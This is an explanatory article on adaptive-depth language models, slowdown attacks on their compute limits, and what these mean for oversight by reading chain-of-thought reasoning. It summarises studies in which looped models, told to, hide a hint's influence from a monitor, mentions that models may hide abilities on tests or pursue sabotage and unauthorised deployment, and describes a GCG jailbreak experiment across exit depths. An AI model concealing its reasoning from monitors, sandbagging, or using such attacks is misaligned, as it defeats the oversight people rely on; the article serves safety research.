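# Adversarial inputs that defeat compute limits in early-exit, mixture-of-depths and looped models

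## How do adaptive models decide how much to compute?

An adaptive model is a neural network that spends more computation on some inputs than on others. An ordinary image classifier or language model runs all of its layers on every input. An adaptive model uses a test to decide whether to stop early, skip a layer for part of the input, or run the same layers again. Engineers designed these models to save time and electricity. Since 2020, researchers have shown that attackers can craft inputs that eliminate these savings, in what they call slowdown attacks.

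Variable depth also matters for AI safety. According to one argument for human oversight, a model that can compute only a little for each word must write out its longer reasoning, where people can read it. This argument works only if the limit on computation holds even when a hostile user or the model's own output drives the model to compute more. Whether it does depends on the kind of limit.

### Tokens, layers and stored states

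A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token. The program running the model adds that token to the text and runs the network again. Inside the network, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates and passes to the next. A final step converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

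Layers have to run in order because each one works on the output of the one below. Full depth, the largest number of layers the model can run for one token, therefore limits how many dependent steps it can take before producing that token. A language model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. Each written token feeds into the next pass, so a model that writes two hundred tokens of reasoning can carry a calculation much further than its layers alone would allow.

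Layers also use information from earlier tokens, through a step called attention. Each layer computes a query from the current token's state and compares it with a key computed from each earlier token. The better the match, the more that earlier token's value contributes to the current state. Keys and values for earlier tokens stay the same from pass to pass, so the program stores them in the KV cache. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two phases that result. Prefilling runs the prompt through the network in large chunks to fill the cache, and decoding then adds one token at a time.

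### Why designers vary depth

The case for varying depth is that most inputs are easy. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) noted that the time it takes to pose a problem and the thought it takes to solve it are "notoriously unrelated". Graves gave recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, a halting unit, which produces an extra output between 0 and 1 after each step of computation. The network keeps working on the same item until these outputs add up to nearly 1. Without a constraint, such a network tends to go on for as long as it can, so Graves added a penalty for computation during training. In one test, networks had to tell whether a list of up to 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Networks without the halting unit got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With the unit and a small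 enough penalty, the average error fell below 5%.

Whether most inputs are easy to classify depends on the task and the network. In *BranchyNet*, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) attached small extra classifiers, called exits, partway through three standard image-recognition networks. On handwritten digits, 94% of test images left LeNet at the first exit. On small colour photographs, the share was 65% for AlexNet and 41% for a 110-layer ResNet, and about 45% of the photographs went through to the ResNet's last layer.

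Extra layers can make a model less accurate. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) tracked a 12-layer language classifier on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its error rate rose after the tenth layer, although its confidence kept growing.

In *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019) applied early exit to text generation. They tried choosing one depth for a whole sentence and a separate depth for each token. On German-to-English translation, their model matched a well-tuned ordinary model while using less than a quarter of the layers in the decoder, the half of the network that writes the output. A token that stops at layer 3 leaves no stored state at layer 4 for later tokens to attend to, so the team copied its last state into the layers it had skipped.

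The copying barely reduced output quality. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) gave a model with eight decoder layers an ideal stopping rule, which ended each pass at the first layer whose top choice matched the final layer's. On news summaries, the model used an average of 1.53 layers per token and scored 38.24 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 at full depth. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires the final layer's choice in advance, but the practical rules they built still made generation up to about three times faster.

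Newer language models leave less room for skipping layers. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, applied a similar look-ahead rule to recent models and let accuracy drop by up to five percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, Llama 3 8B only 0.18%, and Qwen2 7B none. The trend is not uniform, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b could skip 7.26%. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to better training and newer architectures, which leave fewer redundant layers. A designer who wants variable depth in a current model probably has to train the model for it.

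### Confidence and patience

Most early-exit models stop computing once they are confident enough in an answer. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) state this rule exactly in *Beyond Greedy Exits*. After a layer runs, the exit attached to it computes a probability for each possible answer. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, the network gives that answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, the next layer runs and the comparison repeats. If no exit reaches the threshold, the last layer gives the answer regardless of its confidence.

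A classifier might have 12 layers, an exit after each one, and a threshold of 0.9 for stopping. For one photograph, the top probability is 0.55 at the first exit, 0.71 at the second and 0.93 at the third, so the network stops there, having run a quarter of its layers. An input that keeps the top probability below 0.9 at every exit makes the network run all 12 layers. The network computes these probabilities from the input, so an input can keep them below the threshold without being difficult in any ordinary sense.

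Designers have measured confidence in several ways. Teerapittayanon and colleagues used entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability falls on one answer, and let an image exit the network once entropy fell below a threshold. Schuster and colleagues compared three signals: the gap between the two highest probabilities, the similarity between a layer's state and the previous layer's, and a small classifier trained to predict whether stopping was safe. Using the probability gap let the model skip the most layers. For some tasks they also relaxed the threshold as the output grew longer, because a mistake in an early token can affect every token after it.

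An early exit can be very confident by any of these measures and still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues proposed patience as a remedy. Their program keeps a counter that starts at zero. After each layer, it compares the exit's top answer with the previous exit's, adding one to the counter if they agree and resetting it to zero if they differ. The network stops when the counter reaches a preset number, called the patience, regardless of how confident each exit was. A patience of two therefore requires three agreeing exits in a row. For example, if the first four exits of the 12-layer classifier answer "cat", "dog", "dog", "dog", the network stops at the fourth. If the counter never reaches the patience, the final classifier answers, as under the confidence rule.

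In their main tests on a 12-layer model, Zhou and colleagues set the patience to six, so no input could stop before the seventh layer. The model ran 1.57 times faster than at full depth and scored slightly better. Patience guards against a single overconfident exit, but it is not obviously harder to defeat on purpose. With a patience of six, a single change of answer at layer 7 is enough to make the model run all 12 layers, because the counter reaches five at layer 6, resets to zero at layer 7, and is only back to five at layer 12.

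### Skipping layers and repeating them

Early exit skips the last layers of a pass, while *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) lets tokens skip layers in the middle. A small learned router scores every token that reaches a block. A fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens go through the block, and the rest pass around it unchanged. The total computation for a sequence is therefore known in advance, but each token's share depends on its content and on the tokens around it. A token that skips one block can still enter a later one, where attention lets it draw on tokens that went through every block. In the version that performed best, every other block had a router, and only one token in eight went through each of those blocks.

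A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) divides such a model into a prelude that runs once, a core that repeats, and a coda that runs once and predicts the token. Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers in its prelude, four in its core and two in its coda. At 32 loops, it does as much computation as 132 layers while storing the weights of only eight. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, a family of models that loops all its transformer layers up to four times and can stop early through a learned exit gate. Other looped models stop when their internal state hardly changes from one loop to the next. Zhu and colleagues note that looping,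 unlike chain of thought, adds computation without lengthening the text. Someone who oversees the model by reading its text therefore can't see the extra computation.

### Hard caps, stopping rules and average budgets

Engineers can mean quite different things when they say that one of these models has limited computation. The strictest meaning is a hard cap, which the program running the model enforces and no input can change. Every early-exit network has one because it can't run past its last layer. A looped model needs an explicit maximum because a loop has no natural end. Schwethelm and colleagues let the number of loops vary with the input, up to a fixed maximum. Graves set a cap of 100 steps, separate from the halting unit and the penalty, and the trained networks used far fewer.

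A cap can also be set lower than the architecture allows, and it can change for reasons unrelated to the input's wording. Du and colleagues built a serving program that sets loop counts by phase and server load. In one configuration, each generated token gets four loops. Most prompt tokens get between two and four, with fewer loops the longer the oldest request still waiting for its first token has waited. Someone could therefore reduce the loop count for those prompt tokens to two by flooding the server with requests, but couldn't raise it above four by changing a prompt's wording.

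A learned stopping rule decides when the model stops, up to the cap. Confidence thresholds, patience counters and exit gates are all learned rules in this sense, even where an engineer picked the threshold by hand, because the value compared with the threshold comes from a trained network. An input can therefore directly influence where the model stops, anywhere between the earliest possible exit and the cap. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an attacker may "revoke these savings" in compute by steering inputs onto paths that use more of it. A hostile input may therefore invalidate a safety argument based on the model's usual stopping depth, but not one based on the cap.

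Training a network to use fewer steps does not cap the number it can use. Graves describes a variant of the penalty that penalized the expected number of steps, and reports that networks learned to get around it. They put nearly all the halting probability on the first step, which kept the expected number low, but continued computing. The later steps produced much larger values, which outweighed the first step's contribution. Ordinary training, without an attacker, was enough to make the penalized step count differ from the number of steps actually run.

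An average budget limits the mean over many inputs or tokens. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, studied a fixed total budget for a batch of images, where easy images get less than an equal share and hard ones get more. They call this budget a "soft constraint" and meet it in expectation by choosing thresholds on a separate set of validation images. Suppose the 12-layer classifier has an average budget of four layers. If 90 images in a hundred stop at layer 3 and ten run all 12 layers, the mean is 3.9, which is within the budget even though a tenth of the images used full depth. If the images then stop resembling the validation set, the mean can exceed the budget. A hundred crafted images could raise it to 12 with the thresholds unchanged.

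The statistical guarantee that Schuster and colleagues attach to their thresholds has a similar gap. It bounds how far the early-exit output may differ from the full-depth output, but not how many layers the model uses. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution.

A program can enforce a limit on total compute directly, as mixture of depths does in training by fixing the number of tokens each block processes. No input can then raise the mean compute per token, because selecting one token for a block means leaving out another. But the same token could still be selected at every block, so a strict limit on the total does not cap the compute used on each token.

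A language model's input includes the tokens it has already written as well as the user's prompt, so its own output also feeds into the stopping rule that a crafted prompt would target. A hard cap on compute per token holds in both cases, but it doesn't limit how many tokens the model writes.

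## Why would limiting computation per token make a model easier to oversee?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of the argument that a model with little computation per token has to write out its longer reasoning. The paper, which had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends more research on and investment in automated monitors that read the chain of thought and flag signs that a model intends to misbehave.

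### Why long reasoning passes through text

The argument depends on which way information can travel through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Results move up from layer to layer, and attention carries them from earlier tokens to later ones only between states at the same level. A result that layer 20 produces for one token can therefore reach layer 21 and above for later tokens. It can influence a lower layer, such as layer 5, only after the model finishes the pass, outputs a token and takes it back in as input.

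A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because information in a 32-layer model can pass through only 32 layers in one forward pass, however many tokens it crosses. Suppose that a task takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the step before, and that one layer can do one step. The model needs at least seven passes, so it has to write at least six tokens before its answer. It would probably write many more, because a single token carries very little information. But the architecture alone guarantees only those six, which are far too few for a readable account of the reasoning.

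Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a working memory. They claim that sufficiently hard tasks force a transformer to use this memory, and that people can by default understand what the model writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on training. Models learn to predict human writing, so they tend to use words the way people do, although a model could in principle give its tokens meanings that people wouldn't recognize.

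Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues treat this habit as a separate and less robust reason to expect readable reasoning, and a limit on computation per token doesn't protect it. The limit matters for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) expect these to include some of the most worrying tasks, such as starting an unauthorised deployment inside an AI company or performing well in training to gain power later.

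### Counting the steps between readable tokens

The number of layers is only a rough measure of how much a model can do in one pass, because it isn't obvious what counts as a layer, and an attention layer does more work in sequence than a matrix multiplication. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token.

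Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrowed their unit of length from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need. A circuit breaks a calculation into gates, each of which does one simple operation and passes on the result. They allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number. An example is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.

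Gates that run in parallel don't add to a circuit's depth. Summing eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. Summing n numbers takes log2 n steps, rounded up. Depth therefore measures how much computation a model can do in sequence.

A network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without this size limit, any network would count as shallow, because an enormous lookup table could list the network's output for every possible input.

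Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound by counting the steps in the network as its designers built it. Their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Mark the interpretable points, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens of the prompt and the output.
2. From each of these points, trace back through the operations that produced it. At each operation, add its own depth to the largest total among its inputs.
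3. Stop a trace when it reaches another interpretable point, and report the largest total found.

One example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, which takes two steps. The second multiplies, sums four numbers and applies ReLU, which takes four. The output multiplies and sums four numbers, which takes three, so the depth is at most nine.

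Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same count by hand for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, and wrote a program to automate it. The program runs in seconds, but its count is about 28% higher than the manual one because it misses some shortcuts.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
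| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text and take 181 steps each at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. Reading the input and producing the output add 48 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps to the total.

Some experimental models feed their final hidden state back into the first layer instead of writing a token. If no one can interpret those states, each step adds a full forward pass to the model's depth, so a thousand steps make it a thousand times deeper.

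There is some theoretical reason to think that shallow circuits are bad at planning. If widely believed conjectures hold, these circuits can't solve certain problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves in reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one of these problems is planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't establish how much planning fits into 4,490 steps.

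### Which intermediate steps count as readable

The measure depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave much of that to judgement. An assessor could test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what it wrote, or could ask what training shaped the writing to do. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the approach based on training and turned it into fixed criteria. In their version, a point in the computation is a readable bottleneck only if all of the following hold:

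- The model learned to produce human-understandable material at that point during its initial training, called pre-training. Code and images qualify as well as prose.
- Its possible outputs are still the tokens that got their meanings from that training, with no new private symbols.
- Developers have not altered the model so that it treats those tokens as some other kind of data.
- Training has not sent error signals backwards through the tokens to adjust the model's weights, as it does through hidden states.

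The two groups disagree about some designs, such as one in which the model passes on a blend of several candidate tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend interpretable because it consists of ordinary tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such blends never appear in pre-training. If a model reasons through a thousand blended tokens, classifying them as uninterpretable makes the depth about a thousand times greater.

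With fixed criteria, a company can work out a model's depth before training it, from the architecture, the training plan and the way it means to run the model. But the measure then ignores what later training does to the text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, could turn the chain of thought into gibberish without changing the depth. A low depth means that long reasoning has to go through tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them.

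Sheffield and colleagues also measure depth in a different unit, a gate that can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can often do the work of several. By this count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same network. Figures from the two methods are therefore not comparable. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

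For a standard transformer they give an approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in a hidden state, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the large sums inside each layer. For Gemma 3 1B the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed count.

### The mean and the maximum

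Suppose a model with 32 layers and 4,096 values in each hidden state reads a text of 8,192 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of 4,096 and 8,192 are 12 and 13, so each layer takes 48 + 13 + 17 = 78 steps, and one forward pass through the 32 layers takes 2,496.

If the model can loop all its layers up to four times before it writes a token, its maximum depth is 9,984. This assumes that the loops don't share one KV cache, since sharing can make depth grow with the number of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers will rise by a factor of about 1.22 a year if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. At that rate, depth would take about seven years to grow as much as it does when the model goes from one loop to four.

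Suppose that a learned stopping rule ends five tokens in six after one loop and lets the sixth run all four. The mean is 1.5 loops, which at a depth of 2,496 per loop gives a mean depth of 3,744. But the tokens that stop after one loop have a depth of 2,496, and the rest have a depth of 9,984. A safety claim that the model does at most 3,744 steps of hidden reasoning per token is therefore false for one token in six even without an attack. It is also false for any other token that an adversarial input pushes to four loops.

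Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that depth can vary with the input in such models. They expect the maximum depth used in practice to be the most important figure to track, but would also find it useful to know the rough distribution and the largest depth at which the model could readily run well. Their advice rules out relying on the mean, but the maximum seen in ordinary use may still be lower than what a hostile user can reach. For example, a company's records of ordinary traffic might show no token using more than two loops while the program allows four. If a crafted prompt can make the model use all four, the safety claim has to be based on four loops.

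In discussing an alternative definition, they also mention a rule that no token may use more than a fixed multiple of the average computation per token. This is meant to stop a model from doing most of its computation in a few very large passes. With a mean of 1.5 loops and a multiple of two, the rule would limit every token to three loops. But if the program calculated the average from live traffic, an attacker who pushed the mean up to two loops would raise the limit to four.

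Attacks that defeat compute limits are less of a problem for overseeing early-exit models than looped ones. If an attacker forces a 32-layer early-exit model to run to its last layer, its depth is about 2,496, the same as an ordinary 32-layer model's. The attack removes any extra safety that came from stopping early, but any argument that the ordinary model can be overseen still applies. A looped model has no such fallback, because its maximum depth depends on the cap its developer sets.

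### What models can do without writing anything down

Depth limits what a model could compute silently, but safety arguments need tests of what it actually can compute. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers who want to rely on reading the chain of thought must establish that their models cannot cause catastrophes "through single forward passes alone". For an adaptive model, that means testing at full depth, because a looped model that fails a dangerous task at 1.5 loops on average might pass it at four.

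Earlier test results looked reassuring. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes questions that join two facts, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Models often failed when they had to answer immediately, but could answer if they first wrote that the performer was John Lennon. The paper's argument was that the much longer reasoning behind serious harm might therefore also need written text.

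Newer models have weakened that evidence. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to follow a chain of entries through lookup tables without writing any steps, a task that needs exact matching but no knowledge. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model was always right on two- and three-step chains and right more than 75% of the time on four-step chains. The repetition improved accuracy without adding depth, because in a standard transformer it only gives the model more tokens to work across.

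*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes half the time without a chain of thought. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. It is rough because the tests were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell where its performance would start to fall. Six of the 37 were also generation tasks rather than single-pass ones, so the figure doesn't exactly describe one forward pass.

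The time a person needs for a task is also a poor guide to how many hidden steps a model takes. A model might do half an hour of a person's work without writing anything because it remembers a fact the person would have to derive, or because it can check many possibilities in parallel. Still, the estimate makes it hard to argue that current models can do nothing important without writing out their reasoning.

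Sheffield and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to run such tests. A model may underperform when a tester asks it to answer immediately, and it could even hide its ability on purpose. Training it heavily on similar tasks deals with both problems, but may teach it new abilities. Testers also can't measure a model that nobody has trained yet, which is the main reason to calculate depth as well.

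### Does extra depth make the text less informative?

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this directly by changing the number of loops in Ouro, whose default is four. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. A language model acting as a monitor then checked Ouro's chain of thought for an admission that it had relied on the guess. The score compares how often the monitor found such an admission with the smallest share of correct answers that the guess must have caused. In the hardest versions, the prompt told Ouro to hide the guess's influence.

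When the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro was told to hide it, going from four loops to eight cut its score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Its score stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. The deeper runs solved about as many problems, and their chains of thought were not systematically shorter, so neither accuracy nor length explains the drop.

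This is the best direct evidence that a model with more loops can hide more, but it doesn't quite test the necessity argument. The answer was already in the prompt, so the model could use it without long hidden reasoning. The extra loops may only have made the model better at following an instruction to conceal. The software also ran every loop for every token, so the result applies to a fixed number of loops, not a learned stopping rule.

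Wang and colleagues found no sign that looping is harmful in itself. They compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the same instruction to conceal, the looped model averaged 78.75%, and the others ranged from 66.22% to 79.25%. The models also differed in training and ability, so small gaps mean little. But the comparison fits the view that total depth matters more than whether layers repeat.

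### Where the argument is weakest

Even when a model needs its chain of thought, the text can fail to show an overseer what influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models a difficult medical-diagnosis task. They kept only cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without written reasoning. Then they added or removed single facts about the patient and measured how often the diagnosis changed. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

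Bürger and colleagues' explanation is that a model may need to write out its reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values step by step, then take the patient's age into account in a single pass. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when the specific reasoning an overseer is looking for takes many consecutive passes. Even when a sabotage task is long and difficult, the decision to sabotage may not require long reasoning, so monitoring could miss it.

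Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. They expect the number of dangerous actions that need little reasoning to grow as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. For example, an agent with permission to delete a company's records could do so with little planning, so a limit on depth would not force it to write out its reasoning first.

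The depth figures are upper bounds, so a model may be unable to use much of the depth it has. They also count all steps equally, including ones that can't contain a hidden plan. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, gets about 12,200 steps from repeatedly rescaling 16 numbers at a time, which involves no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. An upper bound can still rule out computations that need more depth, but nobody has established a depth below which a model is safe.

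Developers can also train a model to write out its reasoning, instead of limiting its computation so that it has to. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to produce informative chains of thought made them easier to monitor. It is unclear how well this survives further training or deliberate evasion, and a model able to do the reasoning silently could still do so.

### Adaptive stopping as an oversight measure

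No developer appears to use adaptive stopping to make a model easier to oversee. The designers of early exits and learned gates wanted faster, cheaper or more accurate models, and any benefit to oversight is a by-product. Any such benefit from the fixed depth of ordinary transformers is probably a by-product too. Korbak and colleagues suggest that models' dependence on written reasoning may come from architectural limitations that newer designs could remove.

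The companies' commitments concern the readable text more than the compute limit that produces it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research, but reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the model before it. The company has said it won't accept further decline beyond a limit, but according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, it did not say how it would define that limit. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report depth, and it would be easier to hold them to a reported maximum depth than to an undefined limit on decline.

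Adaptive stopping would be an odd choice for this purpose even without an attacker. The necessity argument is about hard tasks, where a shallow model must write its reasoning down. A good stopping rule uses less computation on easy tokens and more on hard ones, so it gives a model the most room for silent reasoning on the tasks where an overseer would most want to limit it.

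## Is a model harder to misuse when it stops at an early layer?

A network that stops early might be harder to jailbreak, which means using a crafted prompt to get help with something that safety training taught the model to refuse. This safety benefit would be separate from any that comes from reading the model's reasoning. If it exists, an attacker who forced the model to full depth would make it easier to jailbreak as well as slower.

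### Jailbreaking the same model at four depths

Najmuldeen and Mousavi tested this on two 32-layer models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026). They added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 using Balcony, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged. Each exit has one extra transformer layer and a normalization step, and shares the full model's final step for predicting tokens. They trained the exits to imitate the full model's predictions.

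The attack was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method that adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. GCG uses the model's gradients to find token swaps that make the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing, keeps the best swap and repeats. Najmuldeen and Mousavi ran 150 steps at each depth, on 50 requests from each of two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. An automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful.

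| Model | Last layer run | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 12% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21 | 12% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 28% | 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 36% | 46% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 44% | 54% |

Each collection has 50 requests, so one request is worth two percentage points. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded on 14 requests against the full Llama 3 and on two against its shallowest exit, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. For Llama 2, the gap was four requests in each collection, which could easily be due to chance. Early exit therefore protected Llama 3 but did little or nothing for Llama 2, although both models had the same exits and exit training.

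### Safety or lost ability?

A model that can't follow instructions can't follow harmful ones either. At exit 15, Llama 3 scored 0.310 on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 0.621 at full depth and 0.25 for guessing. It had lost most of the ability the test measures, so its resistance to the attack may be weak evidence of safety.

Lost ability is a weaker explanation for the result at exit 18. Llama 3's MMLU score there was 0.614, almost the same as at full depth, yet the attack succeeded less than half as often. But MMLU is multiple choice, which is easier than writing useful instructions. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, exit 18 scored 0.581 against 0.792 at full depth, so lost ability could still explain part of the difference in attack success.

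The difference between the two models also suggests that stopping early makes a model harder to attack by reducing its ability. At exit 15, Llama 2, which stayed easy to attack, kept 83% of its full-depth HellaSwag score, while Llama 3 kept only 66%. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, though.

Najmuldeen and Mousavi give conflicting explanations for Llama 3's robustness at a shallow exit. In one place they link it to how little ability has formed by that layer. Elsewhere they argue that lost ability can't be the explanation, because adding the attack strings to ordinary test questions barely changed the scores. That shows the strings did little damage, but not that the shallow exit was as able as the full model without them. They don't report how often each exit complied with the same requests without an attack string, or how many failed attacks ended in a refusal rather than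 useless text. Both figures would help explain the robustness. They also call the models safety-aligned in one passage and merely pretrained in another, which matters because a model without safety training has few refusals to bypass.

An experiment on a different ordinary model supports the sceptical reading. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B. With a quarter of its layers left, the model gave harmful help on 4.7% of harmful requests, down from 8.9%, but it solved none of 120 school maths problems and refused 99% of harmless requests. With only two of its 28 layers removed, it kept 62.5% of its maths ability and 89.4% of its refusal gap, which is how much more often it refuses harmful requests than harmless ones. The model therefore lost maths ability faster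 than it lost its refusal gap. Removing layers is cruder than training an exit, so a Balcony model might behave differently.

In the Llama experiment, Najmuldeen and Mousavi also fixed the exit in advance, so no input could change it, and they used only one attack. To misuse a model with a stopping rule, an attacker would need a prompt that both prevents an early exit and draws out a harmful answer. There are methods for preventing an early exit, but this experiment didn't test whether one prompt can do both. If one can, an attacker might raise the success rate on Llama 3 from 2–4% to about 28%, the same rate as on the ordinary model.

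### Early exit as protection against misleading context

Early exit has a clearer benefit when the danger is false information in the prompt. If a prompt contains wrongly labelled examples, a model's accuracy often peaks at a middle layer and then falls as the errors influence later layers. Researchers call this overthinking. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to exit before accuracy falls.

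Their model stops by the usual confidence rule, except that if no layer reaches the threshold, the program discards the context and uses the full-depth answer to the bare question. That answer also serves as the baseline for the loss, the quantity they want to keep small:

loss = error with context and early exit − error without context at full depth

If error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the loss is 1 when the context turns a right answer wrong, −1 when it turns a wrong answer right, and 0 when it makes no difference.

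The threshold comes from a statistical procedure called Learn then Test:

1. Collect calibration examples, each with a question, a context and the correct answer, and set a tolerance for the mean loss, such as 0.05.
2. Calculate the mean loss on these examples for each candidate threshold.
3. Accept a threshold only if its mean loss is far enough below the tolerance that luck is an unlikely explanation.

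The procedure needs losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work changed negative losses to zero, which ignores the benefit of helpful context. Wynn and colleagues instead add 1 to both the loss and the tolerance and divide by 2, which doesn't change which of the two is larger. Suppose context changes 8% of answers from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right. The mean loss is 0.01, so a large enough calibration set could confirm that the threshold is acceptable. Changing the negative losses to zero would raise the mean to 0.08 and rule out the threshold.

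The measured loss stayed within the tolerance on eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and on a question-answering test with an older model, T5-Large. At a tolerance of 0.05, the Llama models ran 53% fewer layers on average than with the earlier method.

The guarantee covers only the mean loss and, like the one Schuster and colleagues give, assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration examples, so it doesn't hold against an adversary who chooses the inputs. Suppose half the calibration contexts are misleading, with a mean loss of 0.20, and half are helpful, with a mean loss of −0.15. The overall mean is 0.025, which is within the tolerance, but an attacker who sends only misleading contexts causes a mean loss of 0.20. Contexts designed to defeat this threshold could cause a higher loss. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no separate guarantee for harmful contexts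 and no strong one for "specific worst-case prompts". Their question-answering test included passages that people had chosen to mislead a model, but not to defeat the stopping rule.

An attacker could not beat this system just by forcing it to run at full depth. If confidence stayed low at every layer, the program would discard the context, so the attack would add computation but have no influence on the answer. To exploit the later layers, the attacker would have to keep confidence below the threshold until the model had absorbed the false information, then let it rise above the threshold. It may be easier to find a context that makes the model confidently wrong at an early layer, which requires no extra depth.

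### Which layers produce refusals?

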